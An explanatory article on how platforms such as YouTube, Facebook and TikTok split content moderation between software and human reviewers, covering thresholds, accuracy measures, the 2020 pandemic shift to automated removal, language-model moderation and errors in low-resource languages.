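# Human review of automated content removal, in a crisis and after it

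## How do platforms divide content decisions between machines and people?

Content moderation is the enforcement of a platform's rules about what users may post. Facebook and Instagram (both owned by Meta), YouTube (owned by Google) and TikTok all ban child sexual abuse material, terrorist propaganda, hate speech and spam, among other things. They enforce these bans by removing posts, limiting their reach and suspending accounts. Software checks nearly every post and people check only a small fraction, because no workforce could review everything. At the end of 2020, users were uploading more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, according to YouTube's *How machine learning and content reviewers enforce policies*. TikTok removed 184 million videos in the first three months of 2026, about 0.5% of uploads, as Khusoko (2026) reported.

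Platforms have changed how they divide content decisions between machines and people several times. They began with spam filters and lists of banned words, and around 2017 they started to rely on machine-learning models to find extremist videos and other banned material. In March 2020 companies sent most human reviewers home because of the COVID-19 pandemic and let software remove posts that no person had reviewed. Since 2025 Meta has been handing much of its reviewers' remaining work to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

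### The path of one video

When a user uploads a short video, the platform's software computes a hash, a string of characters that works as a fingerprint of the file, and looks for that hash in databases of known banned files before anyone can watch the video. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with California's attorney general, lists databases of child abuse imagery from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. A match needs no new judgement because someone has already judged the original file.

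Most videos match nothing and go on to classifiers, which are machine-learning models that score how likely an item is to break a particular rule. TikTok runs models on images, sound, text and account behaviour. Acting on the score is a separate step. Meta (2022) wrote that one of its models makes the prediction and a separate enforcement system determines whether to delete the item, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer.

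That second step depends on thresholds, the scores above which the system acts. *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes how platforms have used two thresholds for hate speech. Posts that score above the lower one go to a person, and the system removes those that score above the second, very high one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the thresholds are 0.60 and 0.95. A video that scores 0.97 comes down at once, one that scores 0.75 waits for a reviewer, and one that scores 0.20 goes up. If the company then lowers the upper threshold to 0.60, the classifier stays the same, but the system removes every video that a person would have reviewed.

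Companies set the upper threshold differently for different rules. TikTok reserves automated removal for what it calls clear-cut violations, such as nudity, where the argument for it is speed. In 2024, over 96% of what its software removed had not yet been viewed. Hate speech is harder to remove automatically. Guy Rosen, then Meta's vice-president of integrity, wrote that Facebook kept a high threshold for doing so because a lower one would also remove posts by people describing or condemning the abuse they had suffered (Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*).

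Meta ranks items in its review queue by how much harm they could do, how fast users are sharing them and how likely they are to break a rule. A video that passed every check at upload can be reviewed later if a user reports it or, on TikTok, if its view count climbs. YouTube acts on a user's report only after a reviewer has watched the video, while Meta lets software settle some reports. The reviewer may remove the video, leave it up or restrict it to adults. On YouTube, the reviewer may also keep a video that would otherwise be removed if its purpose is educational, documentary, scientific or artistic.

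After a removal, the user gets a notice and usually a link to appeal. On YouTube, a first violation brings a warning and the next brings a strike, a penalty recorded against the account. One strike stops the user from posting for a week, and three within 90 days end the channel. YouTube and TikTok both say that appeals go to human reviewers. Meta makes a narrower commitment in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026). It keeps people in charge of the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, but for a single post it promises an appeal without specifying whether a person or a machine will decide it.

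### The four jobs of human review

The reviewer who takes the 0.75 video from the queue is doing the most familiar of these jobs, deciding before removal. YouTube wrote in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (August 2020) that every quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that its software had flagged. If a flag had been enough for removal, each of those would have been a wrongful removal, meaning that the video was taken down though it broke no rule.

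Deciding appeals takes the same skill but happens after the damage is done, and only for users who complain. In the spring of 2020, users appealed fewer than 3% of YouTube's video removals. A platform that relies on appeals to correct its software therefore depends on a small, self-selected group of users to find the errors.

People also label the examples used to train the models. Some of these labels come from reviewers' ordinary work, since Meta feeds every reviewer's decision back into training. Separate workers produce other labels on request, often through online marketplaces for piecework. When reviewers stop working, the platform loses new training examples as well as decisions, and its classifiers become outdated as slang and rules change.

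The last job is labelling the samples a company uses to measure its own accuracy. Staff draw a random sample of removed posts, or of views, and people judge each item against the rules. Meta may have two people label an item, with a third to break a tie. This work hardly affects individual posts, but without it the company can't tell how well the rest of its moderation is working. For about four weeks around the end of March 2020, while it was changing how it moderated content, YouTube had too few people to label all its samples. It warns that its figures for part of that period may not be representative.

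YouTube said in an August 2020 post that human review is necessary to train its models and "serves as a check" on them.

### What the measures mean

Four measures are common in discussions of moderation, and one example can define them all. Suppose users upload 10,000 videos in a day, and 100 of them break a rule. The platform removes 80 videos, 60 of them correctly.

| Measure | Definition | On the imaginary day |
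|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of removals that were correct | 60 of 80 removals: 75% |
| Recall | Share of all rule-breaking items that the platform caught | 60 of 100 rule-breaking videos: 60% |
| Prevalence | Share of content views that are views of rule-breaking content, estimated from a labelled sample | 1,700 of 1,000,000 views: 0.17% |
| Reinstatement rate | Share of appeals that end with the content or account restored | 6 of 10 appeals: 60% |

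Raising precision usually lowers recall. If the platform raises its removal threshold, it might take down only 40 videos, 38 of them correctly, so precision rises to 95% and recall falls to 38%. Kayyali points out that a company advertising a system as "99% accurate" could mean either measure, or neither.

Recall is hard to observe because nobody has a list of all the rule-breaking videos on a platform. Companies instead publish prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. They count views because a banned video that a million people watch does more harm than one that nobody opens. YouTube's *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* put the company's version of this figure at 0.16% to 0.18% for the last quarter of 2020. Published precision figures are newer. In Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged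 around 91% on Facebook at the end of June 2026, so about nine removals in a hundred were mistakes. That average combines decisions by software and by reviewers, so it doesn't show the error rate of automated removal alone.

The reinstatement rate, which is the share of appeals that succeed, can also be misread. On the imaginary day it was 60%, though only 25% of removals were wrong, and at least 14 of the 20 wrongly removed videos stayed down. TikTok instead reports restored videos as a share of removals. It restored 8.8 million videos in the first quarter of 2026, or 4.8% of its removals, which is not comparable to a share of appeals.

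Since prevalence depends on labels, it inherits the labeller's mistakes, and rare violations magnify them. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system at Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, in which a language model labels a daily sample of what users saw. If θ is the true prevalence, *r* the model's recall and *f* the share of harmless items that it wrongly marks as violations, the measured prevalence is

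*r*θ + *f*(1 − θ).

If the true prevalence is 0.1%, a model with 90% recall and a false-positive rate (*f*) of 0.1% gives a measured figure of 0.19%, almost double. Pinterest therefore has human experts label a reference set and tests the model against it before and after launch. Labelling with the model is about fifteen times faster than human review and costs less than a tenth as much. Meta announced in March 2026 that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence, so the fourth human job is passing partly to machines too.

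### Detection and decision

In these reports, companies often state what share of removed content they found "proactively". Meta's *Proactive rate* defines this share as the items the company found and acted on before any user reported them, divided by all the items it acted on. The figure therefore includes posts that software flagged and a reviewer then studied and removed, though press accounts often take it as the share that machines removed on their own.

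A platform can use software to find most of the content it removes and still rely on people to review some of it. By October 2021, Facebook was finding over 97% of the hate speech it removed before anyone reported it, up from 23.6% when it first published the figure. According to Rosen, the company was also routing posts to reviewers and removing them automatically only when confidence was high. YouTube divided the work in a similar way before the pandemic. Its software first flagged over 87% of the 9 million videos the company removed in the second quarter of 2019, and YouTube explained in the same post that it used machine learning to find suspect content and "send it for human review".

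If a user reports a Facebook page and Meta, while examining it, finds a banned post that nobody had reported, Meta also counts that post as proactive, even though a user's complaint led to it. YouTube mistakenly wrote in 2021 that it could detect "94% of all violative content" by automated flagging. That would be recall, the share of all violating videos that software detects, but the enforcement reports give the share of *removed* videos that software flagged first, which leaves out violating videos that everyone missed.

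Some companies publish the share of removals that software decided. IT-Online reported that TikTok removed 175.3 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, 99.1% of them proactively, and that automation removed 152.6 million, or 87%. TikTok therefore found at least 21 million videos before any user complained but did not leave their removal to automation. A platform could have a 99% proactive rate even if people made every removal decision. For the European Union, where TikTok's filing also covers comments and advertisements, Global Dating Insights reported that software acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025. Software thus makes most removal decisions on TikTok, and Meta states in *How technology detects violations* that most of its removals happen automatically too.

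### How language models differ from classifiers

Older classifiers learn from labelled examples rather than a written rule, so when the company changes the rule, people have to label new examples and engineers have to retrain the model. A large language model can take the written policy as input alongside the post and respond in words. Pinterest's model returns a label, a short reason and a confidence level. The company can then begin a policy change by editing the written policy, and reviewers can examine the reason as well as a number, though that reason is also generated text and may not be what produced the label.

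Meta's automated moderation still relies on human judgment, because the company trains its models on human reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which drew on reporting by the *Financial Times*. In January 2025 Meta was using language models for a second opinion on some posts before it acted. By June 2026 the models had replaced roughly half of its requests for human review, though the company and some of its employees disagreed about whether the models made fewer mistakes.

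### Who the reviewers are

Most human reviewers do not work for the platform whose rules they apply. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) describes how platforms outsource review to firms such as Accenture, Cognizant and TaskUs, largely in lower-wage parts of the world. A typical reviewer judges hundreds of items a day, with seconds for each, and has to memorise complicated policies that change often. Meta has had tens of thousands of contract reviewers in countries including the United States, India, Spain and the Philippines, according to The Tech Portal's *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors* (2026).

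Much of what human reviewers watch is horrific, which is a serious argument for automation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that has criticised automated moderation for years, says the primary benefit of automation is sparing reviewers from such material (EFF (2026)), but notes that the people who label training data face a similar ordeal. TikTok reports that its moderators removed 60% fewer videos for shocking and graphic content over the course of 2024, as software took on more of them.

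The same sensitivity kept many reviewers from working at home in 2020. That March, Central Florida Public Media's *Facebook, YouTube Warn Of More Mistakes As Machines Replace Moderators* reported that some moderation had to be done in the office for privacy and security reasons. A reviewer's screen can show strangers' posts and images of abuse, and a company has far less control over who sees them in a shared flat than in a secure office. Facebook moved review of its most sensitive categories, including suicide, child exploitation and terrorism, from contractors to full-time employees.

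## What happened when platforms sent their moderators home in 2020?

Facebook, Google and Twitter all switched to automation in mid-March 2020. Until then, more than 30,000 people had reviewed content on the largest social networks, according to Politico's *What happened when humans stopped managing social media content*. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had argued that artificial intelligence would eventually solve the problem of enforcing rules worldwide. Brookings' *COVID-19 is triggering a massive experiment in algorithmic content moderation* pointed out that the pandemic was testing that claim.

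The change was a natural experiment, in which an outside event alters one part of a system and people can compare what happened before and after. It had no control group, because the big platforms all lost reviewers at about the same time. The results were mixed. YouTube removed almost twice as many videos as in the previous quarter and restored four times as many on appeal. Facebook acted on more than twice as much hate speech but only about half as many posts about suicide and self-injury.

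### The announcements and their safeguards

On the evening of 16 March, Facebook (2020) announced that it would send all its contract reviewers home over the week, with pay. It did not expect users to notice much. Three days later, it now expected more mistakes and slower reviews, and warned that it would never review some of the posts that users reported. Users could still tell Facebook that they disagreed with a removal, but the company said it probably would not review the post again. It also said it would rely more on software to disable accounts.

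In March 2020, YouTube announced that software would start removing some videos that no person had reviewed, and that some of these videos might not have broken its rules. It would not give the owner a strike for such a removal unless it had high confidence that the video broke the rules. Owners could still appeal, and people would still decide the appeals, though more slowly. YouTube also planned to keep some unreviewed videos out of search results and recommendations.

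Twitter (2020) promised not to suspend any account permanently based solely on automated decisions, because its systems "can sometimes lack the context that our teams bring". Like YouTube's rule on strikes, this limited the harm a mistake could do to the account holder, but it provided no remedy for individual posts that software had wrongly removed.

Facebook's main safeguard was to assign its remaining people to content where mistakes could be deadly. On a press call on 18 March (Facebook, 2020), Zuckerberg said that full-time employees were taking over the most serious categories, and that the company was adding people to suicide and self-injury review because he feared that isolation would lead to more depression. He accepted that other categories would get less attention. When a reporter asked how much the company would rely on AI, he pointed to its published proactive rates for each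 category. The rate for terrorism was 98% or 99%, so he expected Facebook to miss little more than before, at least until the models became outdated without new training examples.

On 17 March, that same week, Facebook's spam filter blocked links to news stories about the coronavirus and school closures, though apparently not because reviewers were being sent home. The blocked links included articles from *The Atlantic* and BuzzFeed, the American broadcaster NPR reported. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, suspected that the machine learning was "going nuts with less human oversight", according to Rappler. Guy Rosen replied that the cause was a bug in an anti-spam system and had nothing to do with staffing. PBS's *Facebook bug wrongly deleted authentic coronavirus news* (2020) reported that Facebook restored all the posts the same day. The timing supports the company's account,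 because it had announced only the evening before that it would send reviewers home during the week, and many had probably not left yet.

### YouTube's wider net

YouTube later explained that it had to choose between under-enforcement and over-enforcement. It chose over-enforcement, letting software remove videos that nobody had reviewed, knowing that some of them broke no rule. Turning the software down and enforcing only as much as the remaining reviewers could check would have kept accuracy high but left more banned videos up. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube accepted lower accuracy to catch as much as possible.

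YouTube removed 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, more than in any earlier quarter. This was about 87% more than the 6.1 million its enforcement report gives for January to March, a figure Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) also noted. YouTube's blog post called the increase "more than double". That is consistent with the first-quarter figure of 5.6 million in TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, but not with the company's own report.

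The first quarter was also an unusually low starting point, about two million removals below normal according to WARC, a marketing research company. YouTube had removed 8,988,500 videos in the second quarter of 2019, according to Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020), and the increase from that figure is only 27%.

Removals grew fastest in the two areas where YouTube had accepted lower accuracy, where they more than tripled. TheWrap reported that removals for violent extremism rose from about 260,000 to 921,000. Child safety overtook spam as the most common reason for removal, with 3.8 million videos, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation*. YouTube's child safety category covers dares, challenges and other innocently posted videos that might endanger minors, as well as abuse.

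Software was the first to detect 10,849,634 of the removed videos, or 95%, MyJoyOnline reported. A year earlier, its share was 87%. Some of these videos still went to a reviewer before YouTube removed them, and YouTube said only that "many" would not. Its figures therefore can't be used to compare the error rate of automated removals with that of removals a person approved.

One argument for automated removal is speed, and three-quarters of the removed videos had ten views or fewer. But Axios reported that 42% had no views at all, a smaller share than before the pandemic. In the last quarter of 2019, 65% of the videos removed after software flagged them had no views, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*. The two figures cover slightly different sets of videos, but the broader automated removal seems to have caught many videos that had been up long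 enough to find viewers.

In the second quarter of 2020, creators appealed 325,439 removals, up from 165,941 in the first quarter, and YouTube restored about 161,000 videos, up from 41,000. The reinstatement rate doubled from 25% to 50%, while the share of removals that creators appealed barely changed, from 2.7% to 2.9%. The 50% is not the error rate for all removals, since it covers only those that creators appealed. But each restored video is a mistake that YouTube acknowledged, and these rose from about 7 per 1,000 removals to 14. A few of them belong to the previous quarter, because Google's *Transparency Report* counts a reinstatement when it happens and creators have 30 days to appeal.

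It is harder to tell how well the rule on strikes worked. Video removals nearly doubled, but YouTube removed about two million channels in each quarter, as one would expect if most unreviewed removals carried no strike. But more than 90% of those channels were spam, scams or misleading, so the total is weak evidence about ordinary creators.

### Facebook and Instagram

Facebook acted against more hate speech and terrorist content in the second quarter of 2020 than in the first, but against fewer suicide and self-injury posts. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) reported that actions against hate speech on Facebook rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million. (An action is usually a removal, but it can also be a warning screen over a post.) Actions against terrorist content rose from 6.3 million to 8.7 million. Actions against suicide and self-injury posts fell from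 1.7 million to 911,000, according to Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury*. On Instagram they fell by 79%.

Facebook began bringing small numbers of reviewers back to its offices in late April, on a voluntary basis. On a press call on 11 August, Rosen said that most reviewers were working again, largely from home (Facebook, 2020). The table below adds third-quarter figures from Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (2020).

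| Actions, in millions | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 | Jul–Sep 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | 1.0 | 0.48 | 1.0 |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Facebook | 8.6 | 9.5 | 12.4 |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 | 15.1 | 19.2 |
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 | 22.5 | 22.1 |
| Hate speech, Instagram | 0.8 | 3.3 | 6.5 |

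The top two rows are the best evidence from 2020 that Facebook's enforcement depended on people. Both figures dropped when reviewers went home and recovered when they came back, and any other explanation has to account for both changes. Facebook's actions against hate speech, however, stayed at about 22 million after reviewers returned, so a shortage of reviewers can't have been the only reason that number was high.

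The fall in self-injury actions on Facebook itself is weaker evidence than it looks. Gizmodo noted that the figure had been 5 million in the last quarter of 2019. Most of the decline had therefore happened by the end of March, and reviewers were at their desks until the middle of that month.

Users also lost most of their power to contest removals. EFF found in Facebook's report that Instagram recorded no appeals in the second quarter. In the first quarter, Instagram users had appealed about 8,100 removals of alleged terrorist content, and the company had restored 690 posts, 500 of them after an appeal. In the second quarter it restored 70, although it removed almost as many posts as before. In the child-exploitation category, it restored 16,200 posts after successful appeals in the first quarter, but only 10 posts in the second. Removals in that category had halved, but Instagram would still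 have restored nearly 8,000 posts if users had been able to appeal and had won as often as before. These figures support EFF's conclusion that far more wrongly removed content stayed down.

Facebook restored far more posts than Instagram did. It reversed 533,000 removals of alleged terrorist content, about 6% of the total, and 135,000 removals of content linked to organised hate groups. EFF attributed the difference to appeals, which it believed were still available to Facebook's users. Gizmodo saw no sign in the same report that Facebook had processed any appeals in either category. Rosen's explanation on the August call supports Gizmodo's reading. Users could register disagreement, and staff reviewed these complaints in aggregate for signs of a fault. Facebook counted any posts it then put back as "restored without an appeal". This method can undo many similar errors at once, but it is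 much less helpful to someone whose post the software misread in an unusual way, because one complaint doesn't reveal a pattern.

Facebook also cut back on measurement so that its people could remove harmful posts, and it could not calculate prevalence for violent and graphic content or for adult nudity and sexual activity. Actions against graphic content on Facebook had just fallen by two-fifths, and without a prevalence figure there is no way to tell whether users saw more of it as a result. For suicide and self-injury, Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) gives only an upper limit of 0.05% of views, so the true figure could have doubled and still stayed below that limit.

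### Why removals rose in some categories and fell in others

When reviewers are scarce, removals fall where a person has to make the decision. They rise where a company lets software decide on posts that would otherwise wait for human review, as YouTube did. The change in removals therefore depends largely on which decisions the company is willing to automate and which kinds of review people can do from home.

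Reviewers could judge much hate speech from home, but Rosen said that pictures of self-harm and child abuse were very hard to review with family or flatmates around. Zuckerberg had also said in March that Facebook's review sites had mental-health support and compulsory breaks, and that the company could not make sure contractors got either at home. Facebook therefore lost much of its review capacity in the categories where it most wanted to keep it, even though it had assigned employees to them.

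The absence of reviewers also reduced automated removals. When a reviewer confirms that a picture shows abuse, Facebook "banks" it by adding it to a catalogue that software uses to find copies. "Without humans banking this content then our machines can't find it at scale," a Facebook spokesperson said in remarks reported by Silicon Republic, adding that the effect compounds over time. If software would find 50 copies of a banked picture, but no reviewer is there to bank it, the platform misses 51 removals, at least 50 of which Facebook would normally have credited to its technology.

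Zuckerberg relied on the proactive rate, the share of removed posts found before any user reported them, but this was misleading because a high rate can depend heavily on people's earlier decisions. In the first quarter of 2020, the rate was already above 90% for self-injury posts on Facebook, but only 45% for hate speech on Instagram. By Zuckerberg's reasoning, enforcement against hate speech should have suffered more, yet actions against it on Instagram quadrupled while self-injury enforcement collapsed. His prediction for terrorism did hold up.

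Posts about self-injury are also hard for software to interpret. In May, months before Facebook published its figures, Gerrard (2020) predicted trouble in *The COVID-19 Mental Health Content Moderation Conundrum*. Gerrard's earlier research had found that people who discuss depression on Instagram often do so through humorous, pseudonymous meme accounts. Users also get around blocked tags, such as those that promote anorexia, by changing the spelling. Gerrard doubted that AI alone could read such cues, and worried that the code words would have changed by the time moderators came back.

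Company policy also mattered. YouTube chose to remove suspected child-safety violations without waiting for a reviewer, and its removals rose sharply, while Instagram's fell by half. Tubefilter inferred from this that Facebook had chosen to err on the side of removing less. That doesn't fit the surge in hate-speech actions, and the two companies' child-safety categories cover different things. It also doesn't explain why actions against child exploitation rose by about a tenth on Facebook but halved on Instagram. Rosen's August post gives no reason for that difference.

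### What else changed that spring

Better software is the most serious rival explanation for the rise in hate-speech actions. Rosen attributed the increase largely to improved detection and to wider automation in Spanish, Arabic, Indonesian, English and Burmese. A reporter asked how much of it came from English posts, which would have shown the effect without the newly added languages, but Rosen did not have the figure. The pandemic may have contributed to these improvements, since Rosen also said that Facebook had sped up work already under way on its enforcement system. That would help explain why the number of actions stayed high, because a company has little reason to undo the automation when its staff return.

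People were also spending more time online. Zuckerberg said in March that calls on WhatsApp and Messenger had more than doubled from their normal level. More posts would mean more removals even if the software caught the same share of violations. On the August call, a French journalist said campaign groups in France had seen much more hate speech during lockdown. Rosen replied that prevalence was the measure Facebook really wanted, but the company had not yet published it for hate speech. The first figure, 0.10% to 0.11% of views, came in November and covered July to September, so there was no earlier figure to compare it with.

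Heavier use cannot explain the falls in removals, and it makes them more worrying. Silicon Republic reported that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had seen a 106% increase in suspected child exploitation during the pandemic, and Gerrard described a surge in demand at mental-health charities. It would be surprising if removals fell because users were posting less banned material, although neither account proves that they were posting more of it on Instagram.

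Platforms were also changing their rules. Twitter broadened its definition of harm to cover posts that went directly against official health guidance, and YouTube was removing videos that discouraged people from seeking medical treatment. Between April and June, Facebook and Instagram took down more than 7 million posts containing harmful misinformation about COVID-19. These policies led to removals that would not have happened a year earlier and gave the remaining reviewers more to check. They don't obviously explain why self-injury enforcement on Instagram collapsed and then recovered.

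Even for that recovery, nobody can calculate how many removals were lost for each missing reviewer. When a reporter asked in August whether human review had fallen by half or by a third, Rosen had no exact number and said that people's effectiveness in their new surroundings also mattered. The first quarter is also an imperfect baseline because it includes the last two weeks of March, when reviewers were already leaving. YouTube's third-quarter figures can't be used for a similar test because the company began to recall its reviewers only in September.

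## How does taking people out change the accuracy of removals?

YouTube's and Facebook's published figures for 2020 show that removals changed when reviewers left, but not what share of the extra removals were mistakes. A worked example helps explain why mistakes were likely. The number of mistakes depends on how rare violations are, where the company sets the classifier's threshold, and whether anyone checks what it flags.

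### Choosing between two kinds of error

Suppose users upload 1,000,000 items and 10,000 of them break a rule. The company sets a low threshold, and its classifier flags 9,000 of the violations along with 9,900 innocent items. If the software removes everything it flagged, only 48% of the removals are correct, even though the classifier flagged just 1% of the innocent uploads. This happens because innocent uploads outnumber violations by 99 to 1.

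Now suppose a reviewer checks each item before it is removed and is right nine times in ten, whether or not the software was right. The reviewer removes 8,100 of the violations and 990 of the innocent items, which raises precision to 89%. Without a reviewer, the company can raise the software's threshold for removal instead. The software might then remove 5,000 violations and only 99 innocent items, for a precision of 98%, but half the violations would stay up.

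| Method | Correct removals | Wrongful removals | Violations left up | Precision | Items a person reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold, software removes everything | 9,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 | 48% | 0 |
| Low threshold, reviewer checks everything | 8,100 | 990 | 1,900 | 89% | 18,900 |
| High threshold, no reviewer | 5,000 | 99 | 5,000 | 98% | 0 |
| Software removes the highest scores, reviewer checks the rest | 8,600 | 1,079 | 1,400 | 89% | 13,801 |

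A company that loses its reviewers therefore has to choose between removing thousands of innocent items and leaving thousands of violations up. Setting the threshold somewhere in between reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In 2020, YouTube chose to remove too much rather than leave more violations up.

The last row of the table shows the usual arrangement with two thresholds, and it is a good argument for some automation. Compared with checking everything, this arrangement catches 500 more violations with 27% fewer reviews, but also makes 89 more wrongful removals. It catches more violations because a reviewer who is wrong one time in ten would have let some of the obvious ones through.

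The 89% in the table also depends on the reviewer's mistakes being independent of the machine's. But a post that confuses a classifier may confuse a person too, and some reviewers defer to the machine. If the reviewer who checks everything upheld half of the mistaken flags rather than a tenth, precision would be 62%.

Real classifiers can do much worse at high thresholds than the one in the example. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tested hate-speech classifiers on tweets in several languages, along with GPT-5.1, a leading language model at the time, which was not trained for the task. Full automation would have either removed large amounts of harmless content or missed a substantial share of the hate speech. Even among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, an average of 38% were merely offensive, meaning crude or aggressive but not targeting a protected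 group. A company without reviewers may therefore be unable to remove hate speech with high precision, even if it accepts missing a lot of it.

The same classifiers were much better at choosing which tweets people should review first. Reviewers could find about half of the hateful tweets by reading only the 3.2% with the highest scores. Platforms have too few reviewers even for that. In the researchers' simulation, which used the best publicly available models and the numbers of moderators that platforms report, moderation prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hate speech, averaged over six languages.

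### Context

The innocent items that a classifier catches tend to contain the same words or pictures as real violations. Satirists repeat an extremist's phrases to mock them, reporters show footage of an attack, and victims of abuse post screenshots of it. One person told researchers from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, that a platform had left up harassing messages despite repeated reports, then taken down the victim's screenshots of them.

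Evidence of war crimes is the most serious case, because the loss may be permanent. A video of a killing can look the same whether the killers posted it as propaganda or a witness posted it as proof. In 2019 EFF wrote a paper on such losses with Syrian Archive, which preserves footage of the war in Syria, and WITNESS, which helps people use video to defend human rights. They noted that automated flagging often happens before any user has seen the post. That speed helps against propaganda, but it also means nobody else has had a chance to save the evidence. EFF recalled this year that Human Rights Watch had warned in 2020 that there was no way to know how much evidence of serious crimes was vanishing. Whole archives of the Syrian war had disappeared from Facebook by 2021, according to MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), an Associated Press story.

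Some removals that ignore context correctly apply a bad rule. The Associated Press found that under Facebook's policy on dangerous organisations, satire about a listed group, or simply mentioning it, was grounds for removal. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) recounts that Facebook also banned posts containing the Arabic word *shahid* ("martyr") and announced only in July 2024 that it had lifted the ban. A reviewer who followed such a rule would have removed the same posts as the software. Restoring human review doesn't correct the rule, although reviewers may notice that it is producing absurd results.

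Reclaimed slurs are a different kind of problem because their meaning depends on who is speaking. These are insults that the people they once targeted now use among themselves, often affectionately. *SLAyiNG* (2025) ran examples of queer slang through two older classifiers. One rated gay men's slang as the most toxic and the other bisexual women's, but both gave their highest toxicity scores to examples with reclaimed slurs. The researchers suspect that the classifiers treated one word as a misogynistic insult, its usual meaning, when queer speakers were using it to mean "amazing".

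A reviewer from the community would probably catch that mistake, but there isn't always one right answer. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), whose authors belong to communities that have reclaimed the slurs in question, reports that attitudes to this language vary within those communities and that automated moderation does not capture this. Human reviewers who apply one global rule would have trouble with these differences too.

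Large language models can use more of the surrounding text than older classifiers and score well on standard tests, but they still give too much weight to wording. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro gave the most stable results across four sets of posts and chatbot conversations. When the researchers replaced the single verdict on each item with several separate criteria, most of the models' errors under one criterion were false positives, which they attributed to surface features of the text. They had checked their new labels only on a small scale, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

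Training can reduce some of these errors. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how language models moderate reclaimed slurs, cites a 2024 paper on systems that can't tell using a hateful phrase from quoting it. These systems censor people who are arguing against hate, but they do so less when trained to make the distinction.

### Languages with little training data

Most languages have few labelled examples for a classifier to learn from. Researchers call a language "low-resource" if it lacks good training data, however many people speak it. *Content Moderation in the Global South*, a CDT study (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025), reports 18 months of research on four such languages: Maghrebi Arabic (more than 100 million speakers), Kiswahili and Tamil (about 80 million each), and Quechua (around 10 million).

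Errors often start with the labels in the training data. Few of the people who label Maghrebi Arabic are native speakers of its dialects, so they mislabel some of it. For Tamil, much of the available text comes from government documents and classical literature, while people online write colloquial Tamil in Latin letters and mix it with English. A representative of one social media company told the researchers that the company sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. Many of the language experts they interviewed were surprised that companies would rely on such systems for Quechua.

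This leads to both wrongful removals and missed violations. Of the 562 frequent social media users in CDT's survey, 41% said that platforms had removed or restricted their content, ranging from 22% of the Kiswahili group to 58% of the Tamil group. These are users' own accounts, and some of the removals were surely correct. Some Quechua speakers deliberately posted in Quechua rather than Spanish because platforms often left it unmoderated. Tamil users complained that well-known slurs stayed up even after they had reported them.

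The best-known figure about moderation in any language other than English is that Meta wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. It comes from an internal Facebook report, one of the documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. ISD's *The Facebook Papers* (2021) dates the documents to late 2020 and the first news stories about them to October 2021. (ISD, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, studies extremism and helped Politico to review some of them.)

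Accounts of the figure differ on who made the mistakes. EFF attributes them to algorithms for detecting terrorist content. The Associated Press, which was among the news organisations that obtained the documents, wrote in 2021 that *moderators* flagged inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time. If that is right, the figure is evidence against Facebook's human review at least as much as against its software. Neither organisation explains how Facebook did the count. The figure most likely means that 77% of the flags or removals in some sample were wrong, a precision of 23%, since Facebook is very unlikely to have deleted 77% of all harmless Arabic posts. It is also about six years old and can't be used as the error rate of automated removal today.

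Other evidence supports the general complaint. The leaked documents also recorded that Facebook had been wrong in nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed, MPR News reported. A review by the consultancy BSR for Meta found that in May 2021, during fighting between Israel and Hamas, the company deleted Arabic posts about the violence at a far greater rate than Hebrew ones, according to The Intercept (2022). Magdy and colleagues collected 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted, most of them about the conflict, and asked ten Arabic-speaking annotators to judge each one against Facebook's rules. They judged that the post broke no rule about 60% of the time. But users had volunteered these posts, and people are more likely to do that if they think a removal was unfair.

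Adding human reviewers helps only if they know the language as people use it. Elswah and colleagues found that a Tunisian moderator might have to judge posts from the Gulf, and that Kenyans did most of the reviewing for Tanzania. Moderators had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day. The researchers found higher user satisfaction at JamiiForums, a Tanzanian site that relies mostly on human moderators and assigns them content in their native language. The site has only three million users, and the researchers doubted whether its method would work on a much larger platform.

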